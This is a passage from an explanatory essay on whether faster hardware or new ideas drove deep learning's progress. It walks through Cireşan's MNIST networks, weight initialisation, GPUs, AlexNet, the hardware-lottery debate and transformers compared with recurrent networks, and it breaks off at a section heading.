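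They used the full MNIST collection, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. These are their five networks:

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
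| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 digits out of 10,000 (0.35%), and for 30 of them its second guess was right. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from convolutional networks. A difference of four or five digits is too small to show that the plain network was better, although Cireşan and colleagues call it significant. But a tie is enough for their argument, since it means that brute force had matched the results of twenty years of clever design. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, combined several such networks and reduced the error to 0.31%.

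A graphics card, the GTX 280, made the experiment possible by running both passes of backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Training the largest network took five days with the card and would have taken more than six months without it. The group said nobody had published such an experiment partly because training took so long and partly because people believed that deep plain networks did not work. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

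The comparison with 1989 supports the hardware explanation. The largest network had over 1,200 times as many weights as LeCun's, and training it took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates. At six FLOPs each, that is 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, nearly 100,000 times the 1989 run. LeCun's Sun workstation would have needed more than 700 years. The idea was old, the earlier machines were plainly inadequate, and the result followed within about three years of the first convenient tools for programming graphics processors. It is hard to think of a case that fits the strong form of the hardware explanation better.

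The training data weaken the case for crediting hardware alone. Before every pass, the group applied new distortions to the whole training set. They rotated, stretched and slanted the digits, and also warped them elastically to imitate unsteady hand muscles. Dividing the number of weight updates by the number of weights shows that the largest network was trained on more than 80 million images, made from 60,000 originals. The same image rarely appeared twice, which is how the group explained the network's success on new digits.

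Cireşan's group put knowledge about handwriting into the training examples by choosing how to distort the digits. A slanted 4 is still a 4, but a slanted 1 can look like a 7, so their program rotated and slanted 1s and 7s only half as much as the other digits. LeCun's group had put their knowledge about images into the connections of the network. The elastic warping was a recent idea, published in 2003.

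All five networks learned from distorted digits, so we can't tell how well size and speed alone would have done. They might have done worse, since the largest plain network before these, which used no task-specific knowledge, had an error of 1%, nearly three times as high.

However, the convolutional network that reached a 0.40% error rate in 2003 also used elastic distortions, and a plain network from the same study, with a single layer of 800 hidden units, reached only 0.70%. Cireşan's group halved the plain network's error rate with larger, deeper networks and much longer training. The distortions made this result possible, but they had been available for seven years, while the computing power was new.

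### Which ideas proved dispensable?

In 2010, most researchers would have explained the field's recovery differently. They credited a way around the problem that had made deep networks so disappointing in the 1990s: error signals faded as they passed back through the layers.

Suppose a network has nine hidden layers of 1,000 units, like Cireşan's deepest one. To get from the last hidden layer to the first, an error signal passes back through eight sets of weights. If the starting weights are random and spread evenly between −r and r, each set multiplies the typical size of the signal by about

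slope × r × √(1000/3)

where the slope is that of the function each unit applies to its sum. The table below uses the steepest slope of each function, so real signals would be weaker. Tanh is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, but it runs from −1 to 1. The range of ±0.032 comes from a common rule of thumb, one divided by the square root of the number of inputs.

| Function | Starting weights | Factor per layer | After eight layers |
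|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (slope 0.25) | ±0.032 | 0.14 | 1/5,300,000 |
| Tanh (slope 1) | ±0.032 | 0.58 | 1/81 |
| Cireşan's stretched tanh (slope 1.14) | ±0.05 | 1.04 | 1.4 |

With sigmoids, the first layer hardly learns. Faster hardware would help little, because making up for a signal five million times too weak would take an enormous number of extra steps.

Layer-by-layer pretraining, which Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced in 2006, avoids sending a signal through all the layers at the start. In *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton explains that one layer of units first learns to reconstruct the pixels of unlabelled images. Its outputs then serve as the "pixels" that a second layer learns to reconstruct, and later layers repeat the process. Backpropagation adjusts the whole network, using labelled examples, only after every layer has found useful features.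 In the abstract of his talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton said that this overcame the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, the two problems that had put deep networks out of favour.

The first results were good but not exceptional. Kurenkov (2020) reports in *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* that the 2006 network had an error rate of 1.25% on MNIST, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, the leading rival method. LeCun's convolutional network had already reached 0.95% in 1998, without pretraining.

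In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio found a simpler remedy for the failure of ordinary backpropagation in deep networks. They traced much of the trouble to starting weights chosen without regard to layer size. Their rule draws each starting weight at random between −r and r, where r = √(6 / (inputs + outputs)) for that layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, r is about 0.055.

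Cireşan's group had used ±0.05. They described their starting weights only as random, but the range happened to suit layers of about that width, and the last row of the table shows the effect. Their networks therefore didn't need pretraining, but they did need suitable starting weights. LeCun's group had also scaled starting weights to the number of inputs, as early as 1989, yet many people who needed this remedy went years without using it, as had happened with backpropagation before 1986.

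Around the same time, three groups found that rectified units worked better than the usual S-shaped functions. A rectified unit has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive sum, so an active unit passes the error signal back without shrinking it. It also takes little computation, since it needs a comparison instead of an exponential. LeCun credits rectified units and dropout with making it possible to train networks of a dozen layers on labelled examples alone.

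That credit is too generous, at least for digits. Cireşan's group trained a network with nine hidden layers without either. When Karpathy put rectified units into the 1989 network and changed nothing else, he saw no substantial gain, which makes sense in a network with so few layers. Rectified units were convenient for reading digits, but their advantages show mainly in deeper networks on harder tasks.

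Pretraining is the clearest example of a method that became less necessary. Kurenkov notes that once researchers had enough labelled data, sensible starting weights and a suitable activation function, networks trained only on labelled examples sometimes beat pretrained ones. Pretraining stayed useful where labels were scarce. By 2022, Karpathy thought that training a network from scratch for a single task was itself becoming outdated, because people could adapt large models already trained on other data.

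Pretraining was dispensable, but it helped to overcome the belief that nobody could train deep networks. Hinton recalled a referee who wanted to reject a paper from a leading machine-learning conference because it was about neural networks. LeCun dates the return of interest to about 2007, when the results of layer-by-layer training were new. Cireşan's experiment suggests that a big enough computer and enough distorted digits could also have shown that deep networks were trainable, but the experiment came three years later, when more people were willing to consider them.

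### Hinton's list

Hinton later put more weight on hardware. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture for his 2012 online course, he described two bets from 1995. Larry Jackel, who headed LeCun's department at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton said both were wrong because the computers and datasets had been too small, and the obstacle was not a missing theory or a hopeless method.

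He later reduced the explanation to four points, which Kurenkov quotes and which slides from the University of Waterloo present to students as the lessons of the whole history. They differ from what he said in 2012:

| Problem | 2012 lecture | Later list |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Hundreds of times too small | Thousands of times too small |
| Computers | Thousands of times too slow | Millions of times too slow |
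| Starting weights | Typically too small | Chosen "in a stupid way" |
| Function applied by each unit | Not mentioned | The wrong type |

Two of the points, data and computers, favour the hardware explanation, and the other two favour the ideas explanation. Data only partly fit the hardware explanation, though. Faster machines make a large dataset usable and can turn 60,000 labelled digits into 80 million distorted ones, but people still have to label the originals.

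In the later list, Hinton rated the computers of the 1990s a thousand times slower than he had in the lecture. He was presumably comparing them with what the best current networks needed, which keeps growing. He was also thinking of speech and photographs, which are much harder to recognize than digits.

Even for digits, how far short the computers of 1989 fell depends on the method. The Sun computer used that year could have trained Karpathy's modernised network, which had an error rate of 1.6%, in less than two weeks. It would have needed to be nearly 60,000 times as fast to train Cireşan's largest plain network in five days, as the graphics card did.

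## Graphics processors and AlexNet: does hardware choose which ideas win?

Cireşan's group trained their digit networks on a card that Nvidia sold for playing video games. To draw a moving scene, a graphics processor repeats one short calculation for many points at once, and training a neural network requires much the same kind of work. In 2012 a network trained on two such cards won the best-known contest in image recognition by a wide margin. The graphics processor has since become the standard example of a hardware explanation, and people also cite it for the bolder claim that hardware decides which ideas succeed.

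### Why a graphics processor suits a neural network

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. One matrix, or table of numbers, holds a layer's weights, with a row for each unit, and another holds the inputs, with a column for each training example. Multiplying the two gives every unit's weighted sum for every example. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units and 100 examples, there are 100,000 sums of 1,000 products each. None of these sums depends on another, so a machine with enough circuits could compute them all at once. The backward pass consists of similar multiplications.

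An ordinary processor has a few fast cores and uses much of its chip to keep recent data nearby and work out which instruction comes next. That helps with a program full of decisions, but a matrix multiplication contains hardly any. A graphics processor gives more of its chip to arithmetic. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used the same graphics card as Cireşan's group, the GTX 280, which had 240 simple cores.

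Fetching numbers from memory can take longer than multiplying them. A program that handles one example at a time fetches a weight, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and goes on to the next. The GTX 280 could read about 100 gigabytes a second from memory, or 25 billion numbers of four bytes each. At two FLOPs per number, it could not exceed 50 billion FLOPs per second, however many cores it had. With 100 examples at a time, it could use each weight 100 times per fetch, and memory speed was no longer the limit. Ordinary processors had the same problem, and their memory was several times slower.

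Moving data onto the card is slower still. Raina and colleagues reported that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that spent on arithmetic. That percentage can't be right, because it implies 20 trillion floating-point operations per second, about 20 times what a good card managed even in 2013. The true share was probably a tenth or more. Transfers still took up most of the time, and the remedy was to leave the weights on the card throughout training.

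### From drawing to general arithmetic

In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung sped up a neural network nearly 20-fold by running it on a graphics processor, as Dean (2022) recounts in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*. Convolutional networks were harder to adapt because their detectors slide over the image. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) turned the sliding into a matrix multiplication by copying the pixels under each position of the detector into a row of a table.

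LeCun's second digit network, for example, had four detectors of 5 by 5 pixels at 576 positions, so the table would have 576 rows of 25 pixels. Multiplying it by a second table, with 25 rows and a column for each detector, gives all 2,304 weighted sums. Neighbouring positions share most of their pixels, so the copying takes up to 25 times as much memory as the image. But it lets the programmer use routines that experts have already made fast. Simard rearranged a network this way, so that it consisted almost entirely of multiplications, thirteen years after he and Graf had removed the multiplications from backpropagation.

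At first, programmers had to present their arithmetic to the chip as if it were drawing. Nvidia removed this obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its cards. Raina and colleagues used it to train deep belief networks, the kind that Hinton's layer-by-layer pretraining produces. These are their times for processing a million examples:

| Weights (millions) | Two-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
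|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 36.9 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45.1 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The speed-up rose mostly because the ordinary processor became less efficient on larger networks. When the network grew about ninefold, from 4.2 to 36.9 million weights, the graphics card's time rose 7.5 times and the processor's rose 31 times. Memory traffic is a likely cause of the processor's slowdown. For a four-layer network of nearly 100 million weights, the card reduced training from several weeks to about a day. Published deep belief networks of the time had one to four million weights.

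The card sped up some designs more than others. When each unit was connected to only a patch of the image, the speed-up fell to about tenfold, because the computation used many small matrices instead of a few large ones. The larger speed-up for fully connected designs therefore gave researchers in 2009 a reason to prefer them, separate from how well they learned.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the photographs by hand. An annual contest that began in 2010 used a subset of ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning programs in 2010 and 2011 relied on image features designed by people and had error rates above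 25%.

Only one team entered a neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, according to Dean's *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019). Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto called their network SuperVision, but most people know it as AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. They trained it for about 90 passes through the images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, according to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).

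AlexNet's convolutional layers hold at most 5% of its weights but do about nine-tenths of the arithmetic, because each detector works at many positions. One forward pass takes about 720 million multiply-accumulates, and the whole training run took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, some 80 times as many as Cireşan's largest network needed and seven million times as many as LeCun's in 1989. The two graphics cards together averaged about a trillion FLOPs per second. LeCun's Sun workstation would have taken 60,000 years to do the same run. If each card was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, as Cireşan's had been, one such processor would have taken more than a year.

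The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

### The machine, the images and the methods

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several parts of their system by changing one at a time. The table gives the reductions in error, in percentage points. Top-1 error is the share of images for which a program's first guess is wrong.

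| Change | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards and about twice as many detectors, instead of one card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling down a unit's output when its neighbours are active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping the regions that a pooling layer summarises | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Randomly altering the colours of training images | over 1 | – |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
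| Averaging five networks | – | 1.8 |
| Training first on 15 million images, with an extra layer | – | 1.6 |

These gains are all small next to a single network's eight-point lead over the runner-up. Adding the second card, the only change here that directly shows the effect of hardware, helped about as much as a formula for scaling outputs, and the extra images helped only slightly more. Most of the lead must come from what all the versions shared, a large convolutional network trained on more than a million photographs.

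The runner-up had the same photographs, so the data can't explain why AlexNet beat it. The Toronto team's two graphics cards were consumer products, so other teams could have bought them too. Unlike its rivals, the team was willing to bet on a neural network and had written fast code for it. This explains who won the contest, but not why nobody had built such a network ten years earlier. To explain that, we need to know how AlexNet would have done with fewer images, a slower machine or older methods.

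The group did not publish error rates for those cases, but they did report that rectified units in a small test network reached a given training error six times as fast as tanh units. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, training it with tanh units would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. The group thought they could not have experimented with such large networks at all using the old units. On that assumption, rectified units sped up training as much as a machine six times faster would have. Dropout offset part of this gain by roughly doubling the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

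AlexNet overfitted without the random crops and mirror images that turned each photograph into 2,048 related ones. Without them, the group would have had to use a much smaller network, which would have had less use for a second graphics card. With only tens of thousands of labelled images, the usual size of a collection until shortly before, most of the computing power would have gone into memorising them. The contributions of hardware, data and training methods multiply instead of adding up, so there is no good answer to what percentage of AlexNet's success came from the hardware.

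Two years later, He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, showed that network design could still be improved considerably. They made a network deeper while reducing its other dimensions, without increasing total computation. Their design needed 40% less computation than AlexNet and had a top-5 error 4.2 points lower. Training took three to four days on a single graphics card. Someone with this design in 2012 could have beaten AlexNet on half its hardware, though finding the design took many experiments on graphics cards.

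Krizhevsky and colleagues came to put more emphasis on data. In 2012 they wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets". In a prologue and epilogue to the 2017 reprint, they blamed the failures of the 1980s on too little labelled data and too little computation, but called Fei-Fei Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

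### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve cards

Google had meanwhile tried to scale up with ordinary processors. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network of a billion weights to reconstruct 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores. They then looked for units that responded to particular things, and found some that responded to faces and others that responded to cats. The best face detector was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

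Andrew Ng, who had also worked on Raina's project, repeated this one a year later at Stanford with far less equipment. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each. Their best face detector reached 88%. The comparison is famous but sometimes misreported. Sara Hooker, whose theory of hardware lotteries relies partly on this example, gives the later system as "two CPU cores and four GPUs", which looks like a garbled description of one of the three machines, each of which had two four-core processors and four cards.

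The comparison also depends on the network between machines. Twelve cards could perform about 12 trillion FLOPs per second. If Google's 16,000 cores managed only a billion each, they could together perform 16 trillion, so Google had enough computing power. But a thousand machines on an ordinary network spend much of their time passing numbers around. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying a gigabyte of weights between machines over Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a card needed only milliseconds per image to compute the weight changes. They bought much faster network equipment.

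They also changed the network to suit the cards. Their first program reached 300 billion FLOPs per second on a card capable of a trillion, because each unit took input from its own patch of the image and the weight matrix was mostly zeros. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared a patch, so the program could compute each block with an ordinary matrix multiplication. This raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion.

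The Stanford group then trained a network of 11 billion weights, which did worse than the one with 1.8 billion. The larger network's best face detector was right 86.5% of the time, down from 88.2%, and its best cat detector 69.4%, down from 73.0%. Coates and colleagues concluded that they had not yet found a method that could make good use of such a large network, even though their hardware could train one.

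AlexNet's success suggests the same conclusion. After further training with labels, Google's network classified 15.8% of images correctly among 22,000 ImageNet categories. A version of AlexNet got 32.6% right among about 10,000. The figures aren't directly comparable because fewer categories make the task easier, but with a suitable method and two graphics cards, AlexNet had done at least as well as a network trained on a thousand machines.

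### Dally's and Dean's explanations

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a conference that "our current revolution in deep learning has been enabled by hardware," according to MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019). As evidence, he said that many of the algorithms had been available since the 1980s and training on large labelled datasets since the early 2000s, but deep learning took off only when graphics processors arrived in the early 2010s.

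Dally's date for the data is too early. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote two years later that collecting millions of labelled images had only recently become possible. Dropout, one of the methods they used, was also new in 2012. Because the data, the graphics cards and some of the methods arrived within a few years of one another, their dates can't show which was decisive. In the same talk, Dally described Nvidia research in which a change of method cut the calculations in training by about 90% without reducing accuracy.

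Jeff Dean of Google gives a broader explanation. In 2019 he wrote that the key ideas dated from the 1960s to the 1990s, but computers became powerful enough only in the late 2000s. As a student in 1990, he had trained neural networks on 64 processors at once, expecting that to be enough for more interesting problems. He later estimated that he had needed about a million times as much computing power. AlexNet's cards were about four million times as fast as the Sun workstation of 1989, so his estimate is reasonable.

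By 2022 Dean gave equal credit to free software that makes networks easy to program, such as Google's TensorFlow, whose importance "cannot be overstated". TensorFlow appeared in 2015 and its main rival, PyTorch, in 2016, so neither could have helped AlexNet. Software better explains why so many people could follow it. The number of machine-learning papers posted online each year grew more than 32-fold between 2009 and 2018.

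### The hardware lottery

Dally and Dean explain when neural networks succeeded, while Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, addresses which ideas succeed at all. In a hardware lottery, an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker, then at Google, calls the years before AlexNet the "lost decades". She argues that backpropagation and convolutional networks already existed, but that the computers of the time were built around a single channel between processor and memory, which made matrix multiplication slow. In her account, neural networks succeeded when people happened to find a new use for a chip made for games.

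She argues that there was a software lottery too. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI learned Lisp and Prolog, which were designed for manipulating symbols and logic and so suited the symbolic approach. People programming neural networks mostly had to work in low-level languages. She says better tools arrived in 2002, with Lush and Torch. But Lush is a dialect of Lisp, so the language itself can't have been much of an obstacle, although a lack of ready-made code for neural networks may well have been.

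Google trained a nine-layer network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, although Hooker writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on such processors. A graphics card made the work perhaps 40 times faster. By Dean's figures, ordinary processors doubled in speed every 18 months to two years until 2010, so a 40-fold gain, a little over five doublings, would have taken them eight to eleven years. That is a long delay in a research career, but it accounts for only part of the lost decades.

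AlexNet's two graphics cards were four million times faster than LeCun's workstation. A factor of about 80 comes from using graphics cards instead of an ordinary processor, and only that part can count as luck. The remaining factor of about 50,000 comes mainly from two decades of better chips, which were also available to every rival method. With the same 80-fold advantage in 1989, LeCun could have trained his digit network in less than an hour. His hardware would still have been about 50,000 times too slow for AlexNet, and he would have had no ImageNet to train it on.

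Hooker's account of the lost decades hardly considers data, or the better starting weights, rectified units and dropout that also came late. This is odd because she introduces it with the Anna Karenina principle, that an undertaking fails if any one of several requirements is missing. By that principle, the lack of suitable hardware is no more to blame for the delay than the lack of photographs to train on. Her explanation fits the period after 1989 better than the one before 1986, when most people who knew about backpropagation doubted that it would work.

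Neural networks are a strange example of the lottery Hooker defines. They lost for a while and then won on merit, with an error rate nearly eleven percentage points lower than their nearest rival's in the same contest. A pure case would be a worse idea that is still winning or a better one that is still losing. She concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of how an idea would have done on different hardware.

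### Capsule networks and the cost of switching

She suggests the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017, as a recent loser. A capsule is a small group of units whose outputs together describe a part of an image, including its position and angle. Capsules that detect parts, such as a nose and a mouth, send their outputs to a higher capsule for the whole face if those outputs imply the same position for the face. Hinton and his colleagues designed the network to better handle rotated objects, which convolutional networks handle badly.

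Capsule networks need several rounds of small calculations to work out which capsules agree. Hooker cites work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that these networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and similar chips. This is good evidence that the hardware puts the idea at a disadvantage. It does not show that the idea is better than convolution, and Hooker doesn't claim that it is. A fairer test would compare the two designs' accuracy for the same number of arithmetic operations, whatever the running time. If capsules were clearly more accurate on small problems but too slow to try on large ones, the case for a hardware lottery would be much stronger.

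Hooker later helped measure part of the problem in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well three popular software frameworks work on different chips. The researchers ran 63 to 65 functions from each framework, including the most common ones, on an Nvidia graphics processor and on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for matrix multiplication. The table shows how many functions failed some or all of their tests.

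| Framework | Failed on graphics processor | Failed on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that did run, 81.4% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. Convolution, the main operation in AlexNet, took only about one and a half times as long, but sorting a list took 6,000 times as long, 948 milliseconds instead of 0.157. The switch would therefore slow down someone whose idea depends on sorting far more than someone training a standard image network.

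But JAX, which Google designed with the TPU in mind, ran nearly everything on the same chip, and 91.8% of its functions were faster there than on the graphics processor. Much of what looks like a hardware limit is therefore unfinished software, which is cheaper to fix than a chip. Mince and colleagues timed single functions in short tests, using software from 2022 and 2023, and they point out that a long training run may behave differently. They measured how many functions fail or slow down when researchers leave the usual combination of tools, but their experiment wasn't designed to test whether those losses have kept a better idea from winning.

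The debate has continued mostly by argument. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out the case that deep learning won fairly on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects. If progress comes from methods that improve with more computing, the ability to use a large parallel machine is a merit rather than luck. Matrix multiplication would probably do well on any machine with many simple circuits, whether or not its makers designed it for games.

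Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are not satisfied with that answer. Researchers now rewrite almost any problem as a chain of matrix multiplications because the chips run those quickly, and nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can take that form. Other hardware has no software, so nobody uses it, and without users nobody writes the software. Building a new chip for each unusual idea would cost too much, so they recommend making the successful chips more general. Nvidia did this when it opened its game cards to other programs, five years before AlexNet.

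## The transformer: a new idea shaped by the processors it ran on

AlexNet combined a design from the 1980s with chips that Nvidia made for games. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use in some form, was a new design when eight researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. They chose it partly because it suited chips like Nvidia's. Since the design fit the hardware from the start, it's impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

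Experiments provide better evidence than dates. Hooker found it hard to say how a losing idea would have done on hardware that suited it, but researchers have since run the reverse experiment by redesigning recurrent networks, the transformer's main rival, to suit the hardware.

### Why a recurrent network goes word by word

A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, the hidden state, which is a list of perhaps 512 numbers. At word t, it combines the previous state with the new word, xₜ (also a list of numbers), to get the next state:

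hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

During training, the program has the whole text from the start, but it still has to compute the states one at a time. State 1,000 depends on state 999, which depends on state 998, and so on back to the first word. The network can't skip these steps because f includes a curve such as tanh, and a tanh inside a tanh doesn't simplify. The backward pass then carries the error signals through the same thousand steps in reverse.

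The standard recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997. Its gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep, help it retain information for longer. But each gate depends on the previous state, so an LSTM must still process a sequence one step at a time. So must the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler version from 2014.

### How attention handles all positions at once

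In a transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query of word i matches the key of word j, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

shareᵢⱼ = e^(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₘ e^(scoreᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ shareᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and qᵢ · kⱼ is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

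*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a blog post by one of the inventors, uses the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Suppose that for the query from "bank", the word "river" scores 2 and the other eight words score 0. Since e² is about 7.4, "river" gets 7.4/15.4, or 48%, of the weight, and the others get 6.5% each. Nearly half of the new description of "bank" then comes from "river", in a single step. A recurrent network that reads from left to right has to carry information about "bank" through four more steps to connect it with "river".

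All the queries, keys and values in a layer are computed from the layer below, so computing one position doesn't require the result for any other position in the same layer. The layers still run in order, but the first transformer had only six to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation.

A network that learns to predict the next word must not use that word to make its prediction. The program therefore sets the scores of all later words to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero. One pass through a text of 1,000 words then gives a prediction at every position. This works only in training, when the text already exists. A transformer writing new text produces one word at a time, as a recurrent network does.

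### The count for 1,000 words

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) compared the number of operations each type of layer needs. For n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, a recurrent layer needs on the order of n × d² operations and an attention layer n² × d. With 1,000 words and lists of 512 numbers, the width of the paper's smaller network, recurrence needs about 262 million operations and attention about 512 million. Attention needs fewer operations only when n is smaller than d, as it usually is for single sentences.

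Those formulas leave out constant factors. An LSTM layer needs about 8nd² multiply-accumulates, half of them for the new words and half for the previous states. An attention layer needs 4nd² to compute the queries, keys and values and combine the results, plus 2n²d for the scoring and mixing.

| For 1,000 words, width 512 | LSTM layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-accumulates | 2.10 billion | 2.07 billion |
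| Steps that must follow one another | 1,000 | A few, whatever the length |
| Steps between the first and last words | 999 | 1 |

At this length, the two layers do the same amount of arithmetic, but the LSTM must process the words one at a time, while the attention layer can process them together. How much time the LSTM loses depends mainly on memory. At each word, it multiplies the previous state by about a million weights, which occupy 4.2 megabytes. The P100, the graphics processor that Vaswani and colleagues used, could read roughly 700 gigabytes a second, so fetching the weights takes about 6 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.2. Over 1,000 words, the fetching takes 6 milliseconds. An attention layer running at full speed would finish in less than half a millisecond.

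A programmer can fill the idle time by training on about 30 texts at once. But the outputs stored for the backward pass then need about 30 times as much memory, and long texts can exhaust the memory available. Vaswani and colleagues gave this memory limit as the reason sequential computation becomes critical for long sequences.

### Motives, training time and scores

"Attention Is All You Need" compares designs by three criteria: how much of the training can run in parallel, the total amount of arithmetic, and the number of steps between distant words. The last doesn't depend on hardware. If each step of a recurrent network preserves 99% of an error signal, only one part in 23,000 is left after 999 steps, however fast the machine. Uszkoreit also gave both kinds of reason, writing that the transformer suits modern chips better and can link distant words directly.

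The hardware also influenced the details. Since 2014, recurrent translators had used a form of attention to look back at the source sentence, and many calculated the scores with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied queries by keys instead, because they could use fast matrix-multiplication code. Without a correction, this method had worked less well when the queries and keys were long lists of numbers. They suspected that large scores pushed the shares into a region where the slopes nearly vanish, so they divided the scores by √d to prevent this.

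"Attention Is All You Need" reports training on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base network took 12 hours to train and the big one took three and a half days. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches human ones.

| System | English–German | English–French | Training FLOPs, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
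| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Best earlier group of networks | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In the paper's text, the last English–French score is 41.0. On English–German, the base network beat Google's recurrent system with a seventh of the training compute. The FLOP figures are training times multiplied by an assumed speed for each processor, so they reflect processor time, not a count of the arithmetic performed.

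ConvS2S also trains on all positions at once, but it scored 3.2 points lower than the big transformer on English–German translation, so parallel training alone can't have produced the transformer's lead. A convolution covers only nearby words, so linking distant ones takes many layers.

### A recurrent translator with the same training methods

The transformer also came with new training methods, which could have helped any network. Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google, including two of the transformer's inventors, tested this in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018). They built a recurrent translator from LSTM layers and added several of the newer techniques, such as rescaling the signals inside each layer and using multiple sets of attention scores to look back at the source text.

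| | Big transformer | Improved recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| English–German BLEU | 27.94 | 28.49 |
| English–French BLEU | 40.73 | 41.00 |
| FLOPs for one forward pass | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| Sentence pairs per second per processor | 50 | 30 |

The recurrent network translated slightly better and needed slightly less arithmetic, but it ran more slowly. Multiplying the last two rows shows that the transformer got about 1.9 times as many operations per second out of the same kind of processor. Chen and colleagues made up for the slower speed by training the recurrent network on 32 processors instead of 16.

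This is the best evidence that hardware favoured attention over the LSTM. The gap was modest because sentences in translation are short, so each processor could handle 128 sentence pairs at once, more than enough to keep it busy. A language model that trains on texts of thousands of words can't process as many at once.

### Recurrence in parallel

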